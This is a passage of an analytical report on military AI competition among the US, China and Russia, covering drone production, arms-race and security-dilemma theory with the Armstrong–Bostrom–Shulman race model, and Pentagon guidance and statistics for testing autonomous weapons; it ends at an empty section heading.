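China's lead is clearest in manufacturing. Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial drone market and over 80% of the global market, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. American drone makers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.

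Market share in civilian drones is only indirect evidence about weapons, but many of the parts are the same, and both Russia and Ukraine build attack drones from cheap Chinese components. In a long war, China could probably switch civilian production to military use, and could stop selling parts to its enemies. The figures are much less informative about large uncrewed jets, which need jet engines and different factories.

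American drones cost more partly because the US government restricts Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer claimed this made them "literally 100 times more expensive", though that may be an exaggeration or apply only to certain models. American labour also costs more. A drone maker in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, about a tenth of a comparable American worker's pay.

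The Replicator initiative is a good test of American output because it had a target quantity and a deadline. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while many of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The US Army now hopes to obtain millions of drones within two to three years.

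The United States and its allies still dominate the advanced chips that let a drone process images on board. China is on course to control the market for older and simpler chips, which drones need in larger numbers for flight control, radios and sensors.

### What do Chinese military writers worry about?

Chinese officers and engineers have written openly about their own side's problems. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA staff wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the arms industry wrote another 16. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

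One worry was the data available to train the PLA's software. Authors from a naval academy complained that the PLA still kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data. It can use data from exercises, but some authors thought exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real combat. A model trained on them might then fail in a war.

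Testing was another concern. Some authors said that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Others complained that tests were expensive and lacked common standards. They wanted developers to test each drone alone and then in a swarm, because a drone that works well alone may fail when it has to share data with fifty others.

Many authors also doubted whether soldiers could trust the software. They worried that it could not explain its recommendations, that an enemy could fool it with altered images, and that it could kill civilians or Chinese troops. They generally still wanted China to develop the weapons, because they saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States.

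The articles help correct the impression given by the parade, but they have weaknesses as evidence. They are at least four years old, which is a long time in AI. Authors outside the PLA may not know about secret programmes, and those inside can't discuss them. The articles could also be biased in either direction, because censorship discourages criticism, but engineers who want funding have a reason to stress how far behind China is. American officials who warn about China have the same incentive to say their own side is behind.

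Some support comes from outside CSET. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reported that Chinese military media carried similar complaints about data, and that PLA writers repeatedly stressed the need for human control. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, added that the PLA might lack skilled staff, and that its centralized decision-making could stop officers from using AI advice well.

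### Does Russia have drones that choose their own targets?

The strongest claims concern the Lancet, which people originally piloted by remote control. Two unnamed US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that Russia was building Lancets that could circle in the sky and pick targets by themselves. The longer version in The Indian Express also mentions "autonomous targeting features", a phrase that could mean any of these:

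- Terminal guidance: an operator selects a target, and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the radio link.
- Automatic target recognition: software finds and labels objects such as tanks, and an operator decides which to attack.
- Autonomous selection: software chooses a target and attacks it without anyone's approval.

The Lancet would be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition only if it could select targets on its own. Even without that ability, terminal guidance and target recognition already help a drone hit its target despite jamming.

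Hardware offers better evidence than the officials' statements. Steckler reports that investigators have documented Nvidia's Jetson processors in Russian drones, and that Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. A Jetson is a small computer that can run image-recognition software on board. A drone could use it to select targets autonomously, but could equally use it for terminal guidance. To tell which, investigators would need the drone's software or logs, or good evidence that the drone had found a new target after losing contact with its pilot.

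Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, mainly small drones that a pilot flies through a video link. Steckler finds that the vast majority of these systems are far from autonomous. In 2014 Russian planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, which they have almost certainly missed. An armed uncrewed vehicle that Russia tried out in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and failed to hit its targets.

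Russia gained an early advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, while senior Ukrainians still thought the idea too crude. Jamming can't break the link because there is no radio signal. These drones don't need AI, so Russia's speed in adopting them is a reason for other armies to adapt quickly, but not specifically a reason to hurry autonomous weapons.

### How much is the American lead in AI models worth?

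Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that the United States had a "six to 12 month lead" over China in AI. He added that the latest evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, had found the lead had grown by a few months. The Cipher Brief reported the exchange.

Michael was talking about AI models in general, not weapons. He also said that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Chips could also narrow it. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips, and warn that looser export controls would help it. At the hearing, Michael defended the White House's decision to sell China chips two versions behind the best, arguing that this would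 make China less keen to develop its own.

A better model helps most with tasks that resemble office work, such as sorting intelligence. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven system then raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. China can't match this scale of combat use, but Steckler argues that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

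The lead matters less for small drones. They can't carry the computers and batteries that the largest models need, so China could be a year behind in chatbots and still make an equally good attack drone. Even the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

The lead also belongs to private companies, whose technology the Pentagon can't always use. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use, and later labelled it a supply chain risk. At the time of Michael's hearing, the armed services were supposed to stop using Claude within two months, though the White House overruled the Pentagon for one intelligence agency.

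### What slows the United States down?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, with autonomous drones as his main example:

- Technical problems: software that works in a laboratory can fail in smoke or dust, or when an enemy uses decoys.
- Culture: the Army spent about a decade trying to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, although units had begun to leave the Shadows behind when they deployed.
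- Bureaucracy: under Replicator, the Pentagon split the purchase of the Switchblade between two offices, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.
- Politics: Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an old surveillance drone, to pay for a better one.
- Industry: builders of uncrewed ships compete with AI data centres for the same engines.
- Testing: the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019.
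- Integration: during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat.
- Oversight: in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, pilots sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to strike.

Steckler thinks the Pentagon should modernise testing and human oversight rather than remove them, because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. He expects a major war to remove most of the other obstacles. But a country can't build factories or retrain an army quickly, so he wants that work to start now.

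The American procurement system can sometimes move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees and no known venture funding, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that it had copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The design was comparatively simple, and Iran and Russia had already proved it in war.

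The eight obstacles explain why the United States is slow, but they don't show that China is faster. Some of China's problems look very similar. A US Army project manager said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Chinese authors wrote much the same about the PLA's data. American auditors and researchers publish their country's failures in detail, while China publicises its successes and punishes some kinds of criticism. Anyone who compares the two public records will therefore tend to overestimate China.

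### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival in this way before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviets could have around 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 claiming a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States already had more long-range missiles than that, counting those on its submarines.

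The Soviet Union did test its missile first, but it was a mistake to assume that it would then build a large force as fast as its factories allowed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this assumption by boasting about mass production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy. Someone could make the same mistake today by seeing a new jet at a parade and assuming that hundreds will soon be in service.

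One famous error doesn't prove that the officials are wrong about China. American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. China's industrial strength is also far better documented than the Soviet missile force was, because its drones are sold all over the world.

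Satellites settled the question of the missile gap in 1961 because missile sites are large and stay in one place. Satellite images might show how many uncrewed jets are on an airfield, but not what their software does.

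## How does one state's haste make its rivals hurry?

A government that overestimates its rival, as American agencies did during the missile gap, may build weapons in response, which gives the rival a good reason to build more of its own. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. This can happen even if none of them wants a war.

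### The security dilemma in military AI

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "security dilemma" describes the competition in military AI better than "arms race" does. He draws on Robert Jervis, who defined the dilemma in 1978, and on Charles Glaser, who later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds by building enough to restore the old balance, both countries have spent money and neither is safer.

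A race can leave both states worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared that France was working on the same weapon. Gas then increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

AI may make the dilemma harder to escape, because software is difficult to measure. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that governments can compare how many ships and tanks they have, but may have no way to compare two programs for controlling drone swarms except by fighting. So they rely on what they can see, and according to The Indian Express, American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals.

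Rival states can also learn of each other's haste from speeches. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the armed services to "accelerate like hell" in adopting it. Hegseth was speaking to his own officials, but foreign governments could hear him too.

A state can hurry by letting machines make decisions faster in battle or by putting new systems into service sooner. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, worried about how the United States would respond if a rival's machines decided faster than people could, even if they decided badly. The startups' argument is mostly about getting weapons into service sooner. The danger of doing so is that each side cuts its testing because it expects the other to do the same.

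### From the Beijing parade to the Ohio factory

One recent exchange seems to follow this pattern. The Indian Express reports that after China's parade in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme for uncrewed jets was behind, and US officials pushed American defence companies to increase their efforts. In March 2026 Anduril began producing an uncrewed jet, the FQ-44 or Fury, in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. An unnamed defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

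Some of these links have much better evidence than others:

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| China displayed the jets | Public parade | Strong |
| US officials decided that they were behind | Three unnamed officials | Moderate |
| Officials pushed companies to step up | News report that names no official, company or date | Fairly weak |
| Anduril started production in March 2026 | Company announcement and reporters' visits | Strong |
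| The push caused the early start | One unnamed official | Weak, mostly inferred |
| China sped up because of the factory | None | Unknown |

Anduril announced its Ohio factory more than seven months before the parade, so the parade can't explain why the factory exists. The first Ohio-built Fury came off the line on 27 July 2026, 557 days after the announcement, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*, which dates the announcement to mid-January 2025. Anduril also set its July 2026 production target in 2025, according to Defense One's *Anduril* (2026). At most, the parade explains why production began three months early.

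Even those three months are uncertain. In Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*, the company said production would begin in the second quarter of 2026. A start in late March was between a few days and three months ahead of that target.

The production that began in March was also limited at first. Just before it started, reporters saw a largely empty building with 22 workstations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). About 30 workers were to build the first jets there, and the first one was not finished until late July.

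Anduril had several reasons to hurry that had little to do with the parade. It was still competing with General Atomics for the Air Force's production contract, which it won in June, and a working factory was a good advertisement. Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, links the surge in American interest in drones to their use in Ukraine and Iran.

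Ohio also wanted the factory. According to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026), a state development body promised $310 million in grants, more than a third of Anduril's own $910 million commitment, and a tax credit could be worth over $450 million more. In return, Anduril promised 4,008 jobs by 2035.

Starting the account with the Beijing parade is also arbitrary. The US Air Force's contest was already under way, and some of the Chinese jets looked like copies of Western ones, so a Chinese officer could reasonably describe the parade as a response to the American programme.

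The parade probably added to the pressure on American firms, since officials had reason to cite it in defence of a programme. But to show that it changed Anduril's schedule, we would need the company's plans from before and after September 2025, or a record of what officials asked the company to do.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model to study why a competitor would take risks that could ruin it. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

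With two teams, the rules are:

- One team is more capable than the other, by an amount *d*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams.
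- If the winner succeeds, the loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If both teams know each other's capability, the stronger team always wins, and the paper puts its safety level at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. The paper explains this only briefly, but the result is easy to check. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

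*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*.

For example, if *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by reducing its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning would be worth 0.2 and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader were more careful and chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing, so the follower would overtake.

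With the same lead of 0.2, the risk rises steeply as the teams mind losing more:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*d*/*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader would choose complete safety if it had no competitor. It takes risks only because the follower would otherwise overtake it, even though the follower never wins.

A longer lead reduces the risk. If *d* were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the risk at *e* = 0.5 would fall from 60% to 20%. This gives the startups' argument some support, because a country that is well ahead can do more testing. But both sides can try to pull ahead, and if they improve equally fast, the gap stays the same.

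Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. Suppose there are two teams, *e* = 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas then give a 50% risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and an average risk of 67% if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

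Governments often have wrong information rather than none. If the leader in the example believed its lead was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, then at *e* = 0.5 it would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The risk would rise from 60% to 80% even though the rival had done nothing new. This case goes a little beyond the original model, which assumes that the teams' information is accurate, but it suggests that exaggerating a rival's progress can be dangerous in itself.

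### How well does the model fit weapons?

The model fits weapons badly in one important way. In it, a disaster ruins both teams equally, but a faulty drone usually harms its user first. If the drone gets lost or attacks a friendly vehicle, the army that fielded it loses equipment or soldiers and the enemy benefits, so armies have a strong reason to test their drones.

We can change the model to allow for this by assuming that a failure harms only the winner, and leaves the other side as well off as if its own project had succeeded. Letting the leader win is then worth 1 − *se* to the follower, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of (1 + *d*)/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. With *d* = 0.2, the risks at the three levels of enmity fall from 20%, 60% and 80% to 4%, 20% and 40%. This version isn't in the paper, and its numbers are no more realistic than the original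 ones. But it shows that an army's interest in weapons that work can remove much of the danger, though not all of it.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lowering safety and security standards to beat China could itself put the United States at a disadvantage, because its enemies could exploit the resulting flaws.

The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, but losses in a real weapons programme are divided very unevenly, and the people who decide how much testing is enough may have the least to lose. If a drone fails, the firm may lose future orders and some of its reputation, while soldiers who relied on the drone may die. Civilians near the target, who had no say in the contract and usually nothing to gain from it, may also die.

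Scharre's example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that can land like a helicopter, shows how a military's interest in safety can fail to ensure thorough testing. GAO found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift as it descends through its own disturbed air. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. That deadline was domestic, so a military can cut testing even without pressure from a close foreign rival.

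Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. More than 5,000 US servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the services. Some of that risk is unavoidable in a dangerous job, but a military used to such losses may not slow down after a few failures.

Another difference makes weapons less dangerous than the model implies. The model's race ends when one team wins, but military competition goes on for decades, and a country that fields a drone after its rival can still use it and learn from the rival's mistakes. Scharre told Rodriguez that working out how to use a technology usually matters more than getting it first, and gave the tank as an example. If so, losing one round should do much less harm than the model's higher values of *e* imply.

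### What do the firms add?

Two governments would compete even without startups, but the firms add a commercial contest with its own deadlines and losers.

Defence startups also publicise the threat. At the July 2026 ceremony for the first Ohio-built Fury drone, Anduril's cofounder Matt Grimm complained that earlier ways of building weapons had led to low-rate production "while threats to our country have only accelerated" (WVXU, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026). The speech was a sales pitch to American buyers, but Chinese officials who want a larger budget can quote it to their own government.

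Sales to allies bring more countries into the contest. *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production* quotes Keith Flynn, Anduril's head of production, as saying that industry needed to make these weapons "for ourselves and for our allies". The company already has a factory in Australia. China therefore has to consider how many drones all of Anduril's customers could send to a war, as well as how many the United States owns.

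If allies share a product and their test results, they behave more like one team, and in most versions of the model having fewer teams lowers the risk. But if each ally assumes that another has tested the product, the same fault could reach all of them.

Competition for contracts may be the most direct pressure to hurry. The Air Force planned to order at least 100 uncrewed jets from the winner of its contest, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. Before it knew whether it had won, Anduril opened a production line that could eventually build up to 150 a year. "We need to deploy capacity as fast as we possibly can," Flynn told reporters. If General Atomics had won, Anduril could have used the building for other weapons, but it would have lost the Fury's main customer, a large and immediate loss even if China had stopped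 building jets.

The pressure can continue after a company wins a contract. In February 2026 Anduril announced that one of its Fury drones had switched in mid-air between Anduril's own flight software and Shield AI's, according to Defense One. If the Air Force can change the software without buying a new aircraft, each software supplier has to keep improving its product or risk being replaced.

Whether competition makes weapons less safe depends a great deal on what the Pentagon measures. A firm that skips tests should lose if the Pentagon flies the competing products under difficult conditions and chooses the most reliable one, but it may well win if the Pentagon mainly rewards early delivery.

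### Is this an arms race?

Scharre thinks that it isn't, at least by the usual definition. He uses one that Michael Wallace, a political scientist, proposed in 1979. Under Wallace's definition, an arms race requires all of the following:

- Two or more nations increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- The increase comes from their military rivalry, not from separate domestic causes.
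- The nations have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at about 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. The United States and China arguably meet the condition that rivals be comparable, but Scharre argued that military AI failed the spending test. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a 2025 interview he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use AI best.

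Spending has risen since his article. The Indian Express reports that the Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $5 billion, because an autonomous system includes an airframe and an engine as well as AI. If the two were comparable, they would imply growth of roughly 15 to 17% a year before inflation, which is in the range Wallace associated with arms races. Wallace's test also applies to total military spending, and $13 billion is a small part of that. China's budget is secret, so nobody outside can run the same test on both countries.

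The more that domestic causes, such as jobs in Ohio and returns to investors, drive the spending, the less it counts as an arms race under Wallace's definition, but a rushed weapon is just as dangerous whatever the reason for the rush.

Scharre still considers the competition dangerous. In a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, summarised by CNAS (2019), the think tank where he works, he argued that the real danger was a belief in a race, which would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind. In the 2021 article he called this a "race to the bottom" on safety. He added that a slow bureaucracy doesn't protect against it, because a programme such as the F-35 can be slow overall and still rush its testing. He wants governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race, since it encourages rivals to take shortcuts.

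His argument about words is convincing, but it doesn't rule out haste on particular projects. A country with an ordinary defence budget can still cut the tests on a particular drone. Test schedules are more useful than total spending for finding out whether that is happening.

A more recent paper raises doubts about how far the competition spreads. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. Part of their argument has two steps, which they call "not equally secure":

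1. Smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI.
2. That progress feeds an arms race between great powers, and makes war between them more likely.

Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain of the claim about development and spread. China, for instance, supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Iran has used lessons from its drones in Ukraine to improve weapons for the Houthis and Hezbollah. They are much less sure of the claim about great powers. They still expect arms-race dynamics to intensify, so most of their doubt is about whether this would lead to war.

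One reason for doubt is that drones may favour the defender. In Ukraine they have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks. If a weapon is better for defence than for attack, buying more of it frightens a state's neighbours less, which weakens the security dilemma. Kempkey and colleagues also cite Scharre's objection to the term "arms race", so the two works are not independent on that point.

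Two countries can modernise in parallel without reacting to each other. They may buy similar drones because the technology has become cheap and useful, just as they both bought computers. In a true race, each would change its plans in response to the other, and would probably slow down if the other stopped.

By that standard, the Ohio factory looks more like parallel modernisation than a race, except perhaps for the last three months of its schedule.

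## What does it take to show that a military AI system works?

Haste does the most harm when it removes a test that would have found a serious fault. A hypothetical loitering munition with a camera and vehicle-recognition software can illustrate which tests those are. In its first mode, it labels vehicles and shows them to an operator, who approves each strike. In its second, used when jamming cuts the radio link, it attacks tanks without approval. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the munition is semi-autonomous in the first mode and autonomous in the second.

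Two Pentagon documents describe how to test such a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on developmental testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing. It comes from DOT&E, an office the Pentagon has since cut back, and does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

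### Intended use and data

Testing starts with a written statement of what the munition is for. According to the guidebook, the statement should define the decisions the munition has to make, the conditions in which it will make them, and how to judge whether a decision was good. Military requirements, such as "recognises enemy armour", are often too vague to test. A testable requirement would be that, in daylight and from 500 metres up, the munition labels a civilian vehicle as a tank less than once in 100 sightings.

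Tests can measure a military AI system's error rate, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. For example, an army might accept one error in 100 when an operator approves each strike, but only one in 1,000 when the munition attacks by itself.

The next step is to check the data. The manual describes four sets of examples. Developers train the software on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it has to include examples unlike the training data.

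The fourth set can reveal that the software has learned to respond to the wrong feature. The guidebook's example is a driverless vehicle that might stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, because its software never learned what a stop sign is. If most of the company's tank photographs showed tanks in mud, the munition might have learned to recognise churned-up ground instead of tanks. It would then score well on the company's own pictures but miss a tank on a road.

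Testers also need to see the training data to tell what is missing from it. The manual makes programme managers responsible for getting testers access. That is harder when the company paid for development, so the contract has to require access from the start.

### Simulation and hardware tests

A simulation can test a series of decisions, while photographs test the software one picture at a time. For example, if a munition is tracking a tank that drives behind a building and a bus comes out the other side, a simulation can show whether the software mistakes the bus for the tank. The guidebook estimates that fast simulators can run the software through trillions of scenarios. It recommends government-owned simulators so that the developer's goals don't bias the results.

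But a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If they left out smoke from burning tyres, even a trillion runs provide no evidence about how the system performs in smoke. According to the guidebook, methods that cover a huge number of situations can do so only because they simplify, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

Testers should alternate between simulation and real flights. Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will recognise 95% of tanks in light rain, or 38 out of 40, but in 40 real flights it recognises only 30. The simulator is probably wrong, perhaps because it ignores water on the lens. The team should correct it, rerun the earlier simulations, and use the results to choose the next flights. If simulation and flights then agreed in rain, that would be good evidence that the simulator is accurate in rain, but much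 weaker evidence that it is accurate in snow.

Hardware tests run the software on the munition's own small computer. Engineers often have to compress an AI model to fit it on board, which can change the model's answers. The smaller computer may also be slower. If it takes two seconds to label a lorry moving at 15 metres a second, the lorry will have moved 30 metres before the label appears. A simulation on a fast laboratory machine might not reveal this delay.

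### Flights and trials with troops

Test flights under jamming show how a weapon's parts affect one another outdoors. The camera and recognition software might work perfectly while the jammer corrupts the satellite navigation, so that the munition correctly identifies a tank outside the area where it is allowed to strike. Testers can make some flights harder by feeding simulated targets and threats to a real aircraft.

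The company's own pilots, who know the product's weaknesses, usually fly these trials. Trials with ordinary troops show whether tired soldiers with other jobs to do can use the product too. The manual requires testers to check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

Operators may come to trust the software too much. Testers could measure this by planting false labels during a trial. If the operators approved 15 out of 60, they would have caught 75% of the planted errors. That rate could overstate how well they would catch the software's real mistakes, which will often involve vehicles that look like tanks on a blurred video and are likely to fool a person too. Operators may also become less careful over time, because someone who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one.

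Monitoring a system after it is fielded can reveal situations that nobody thought to test. The guidebook warns that many of the most serious failures are too rare for testers to find them all beforehand. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) want the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life, not as a single event. The manual calls for ways to detect when incoming data starts to differ from the data the software learned on, and to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

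A loitering munition is unusually hard to monitor because it destroys its records when it strikes. It would have to transmit its last pictures before impact, and a jammer could prevent that, so the army would know least about the missions with the heaviest jamming.

No step is enough by itself, so the guidebook recommends combining the results in an assurance case. This is a written argument that divides a large claim, such as "the munition is safe to use near civilians", into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. It should also list the reasons the claim might be false. An entry such as "none of the trials included a bus" gives a commander something specific to act on. However, nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

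### The arithmetic of rare failures

How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare? If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

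If a company shows a general 20 strikes without a failure, the weapon's failure rate could still be about 14%, or almost one in seven. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% by the same standard, the company needs about 300 trials without a failure.

A single failure makes testing take much longer. The calculation then uses the probability of at most one failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the bound rises to about 4.74/*n*.

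| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 474 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The difference matters in a large war. If an army used 10,000 of these munitions, 100 would fail at a 1% failure rate and 10 at a 0.1% rate.

A weapon that meets the required failure rate can easily fail a test of this kind. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The army should therefore plan for more than 300 trials and decide in advance when to stop. If testers continue until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

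After a failure, the company will probably say it has fixed the fault and ask the testers to ignore that trial. This is reasonable if a bolt came loose. But if the company retrained the recognition software, the munition's earlier successes are uncertain evidence too, because they came from different software.

### Why one range in good weather isn't enough

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company flies 300 trials over one desert range, using ten arrangements of vehicles 30 times each. If the software always gives the same answer to the same arrangement, the company has effectively run only ten trials. It can truthfully report 300 successes, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

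Results from real trials are usually partly correlated. For *n* trials, survey statisticians estimate the effective number as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 flights a day for ten days and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 flights count as about 77, and the bound on the failure rate is about 4% instead of 1%. A flight over 40 parked lorries likewise counts as fewer than 40 trials.

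Even independent trials provide evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. Suppose a munition fails 0.1% of the time in clear weather and 20% of the time in snow. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 clear-weather trials without a failure, but if a quarter of its wartime missions take place in snow, it will fail on about 5% of all missions.

The mixture of vehicles matters too. Say the software recognises 96% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, both on the range and in war:

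| | Test range | Road in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 100 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 1,900 |
| Tanks correctly labelled | 96 | 96 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled as tanks | 1 | 19 |
| Share of "tank" labels that are wrong | 1% | 17% |

The software is equally good at telling tanks from civilian vehicles on the range and on the road. But on the road, one in six of the vehicles it labels as tanks is not a tank, because there are many more civilian vehicles to mislabel. An operator who learned on the range to trust the label would be badly prepared for the road.

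The guidebook therefore favours trials across many conditions over repeated trials in the same one. It estimates that weather, terrain, background traffic, threats and friendly forces could combine in billions to trillions of ways, too many to test them all. Twelve factors with ten settings each give a trillion combinations, which would take nearly 32,000 years to test at one per second.

Testers can make this more manageable with combinatorial testing, which means choosing trials so that every pair of settings, such as snow and low sun, occurs together at least once. With the same twelve factors, that takes at least 100 trials, and in practice somewhat more. These trials would reveal a fault that appears whenever snow and low sun coincide, but could miss one that also requires a white lorry.

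### Unfamiliar conditions and an enemy who adapts

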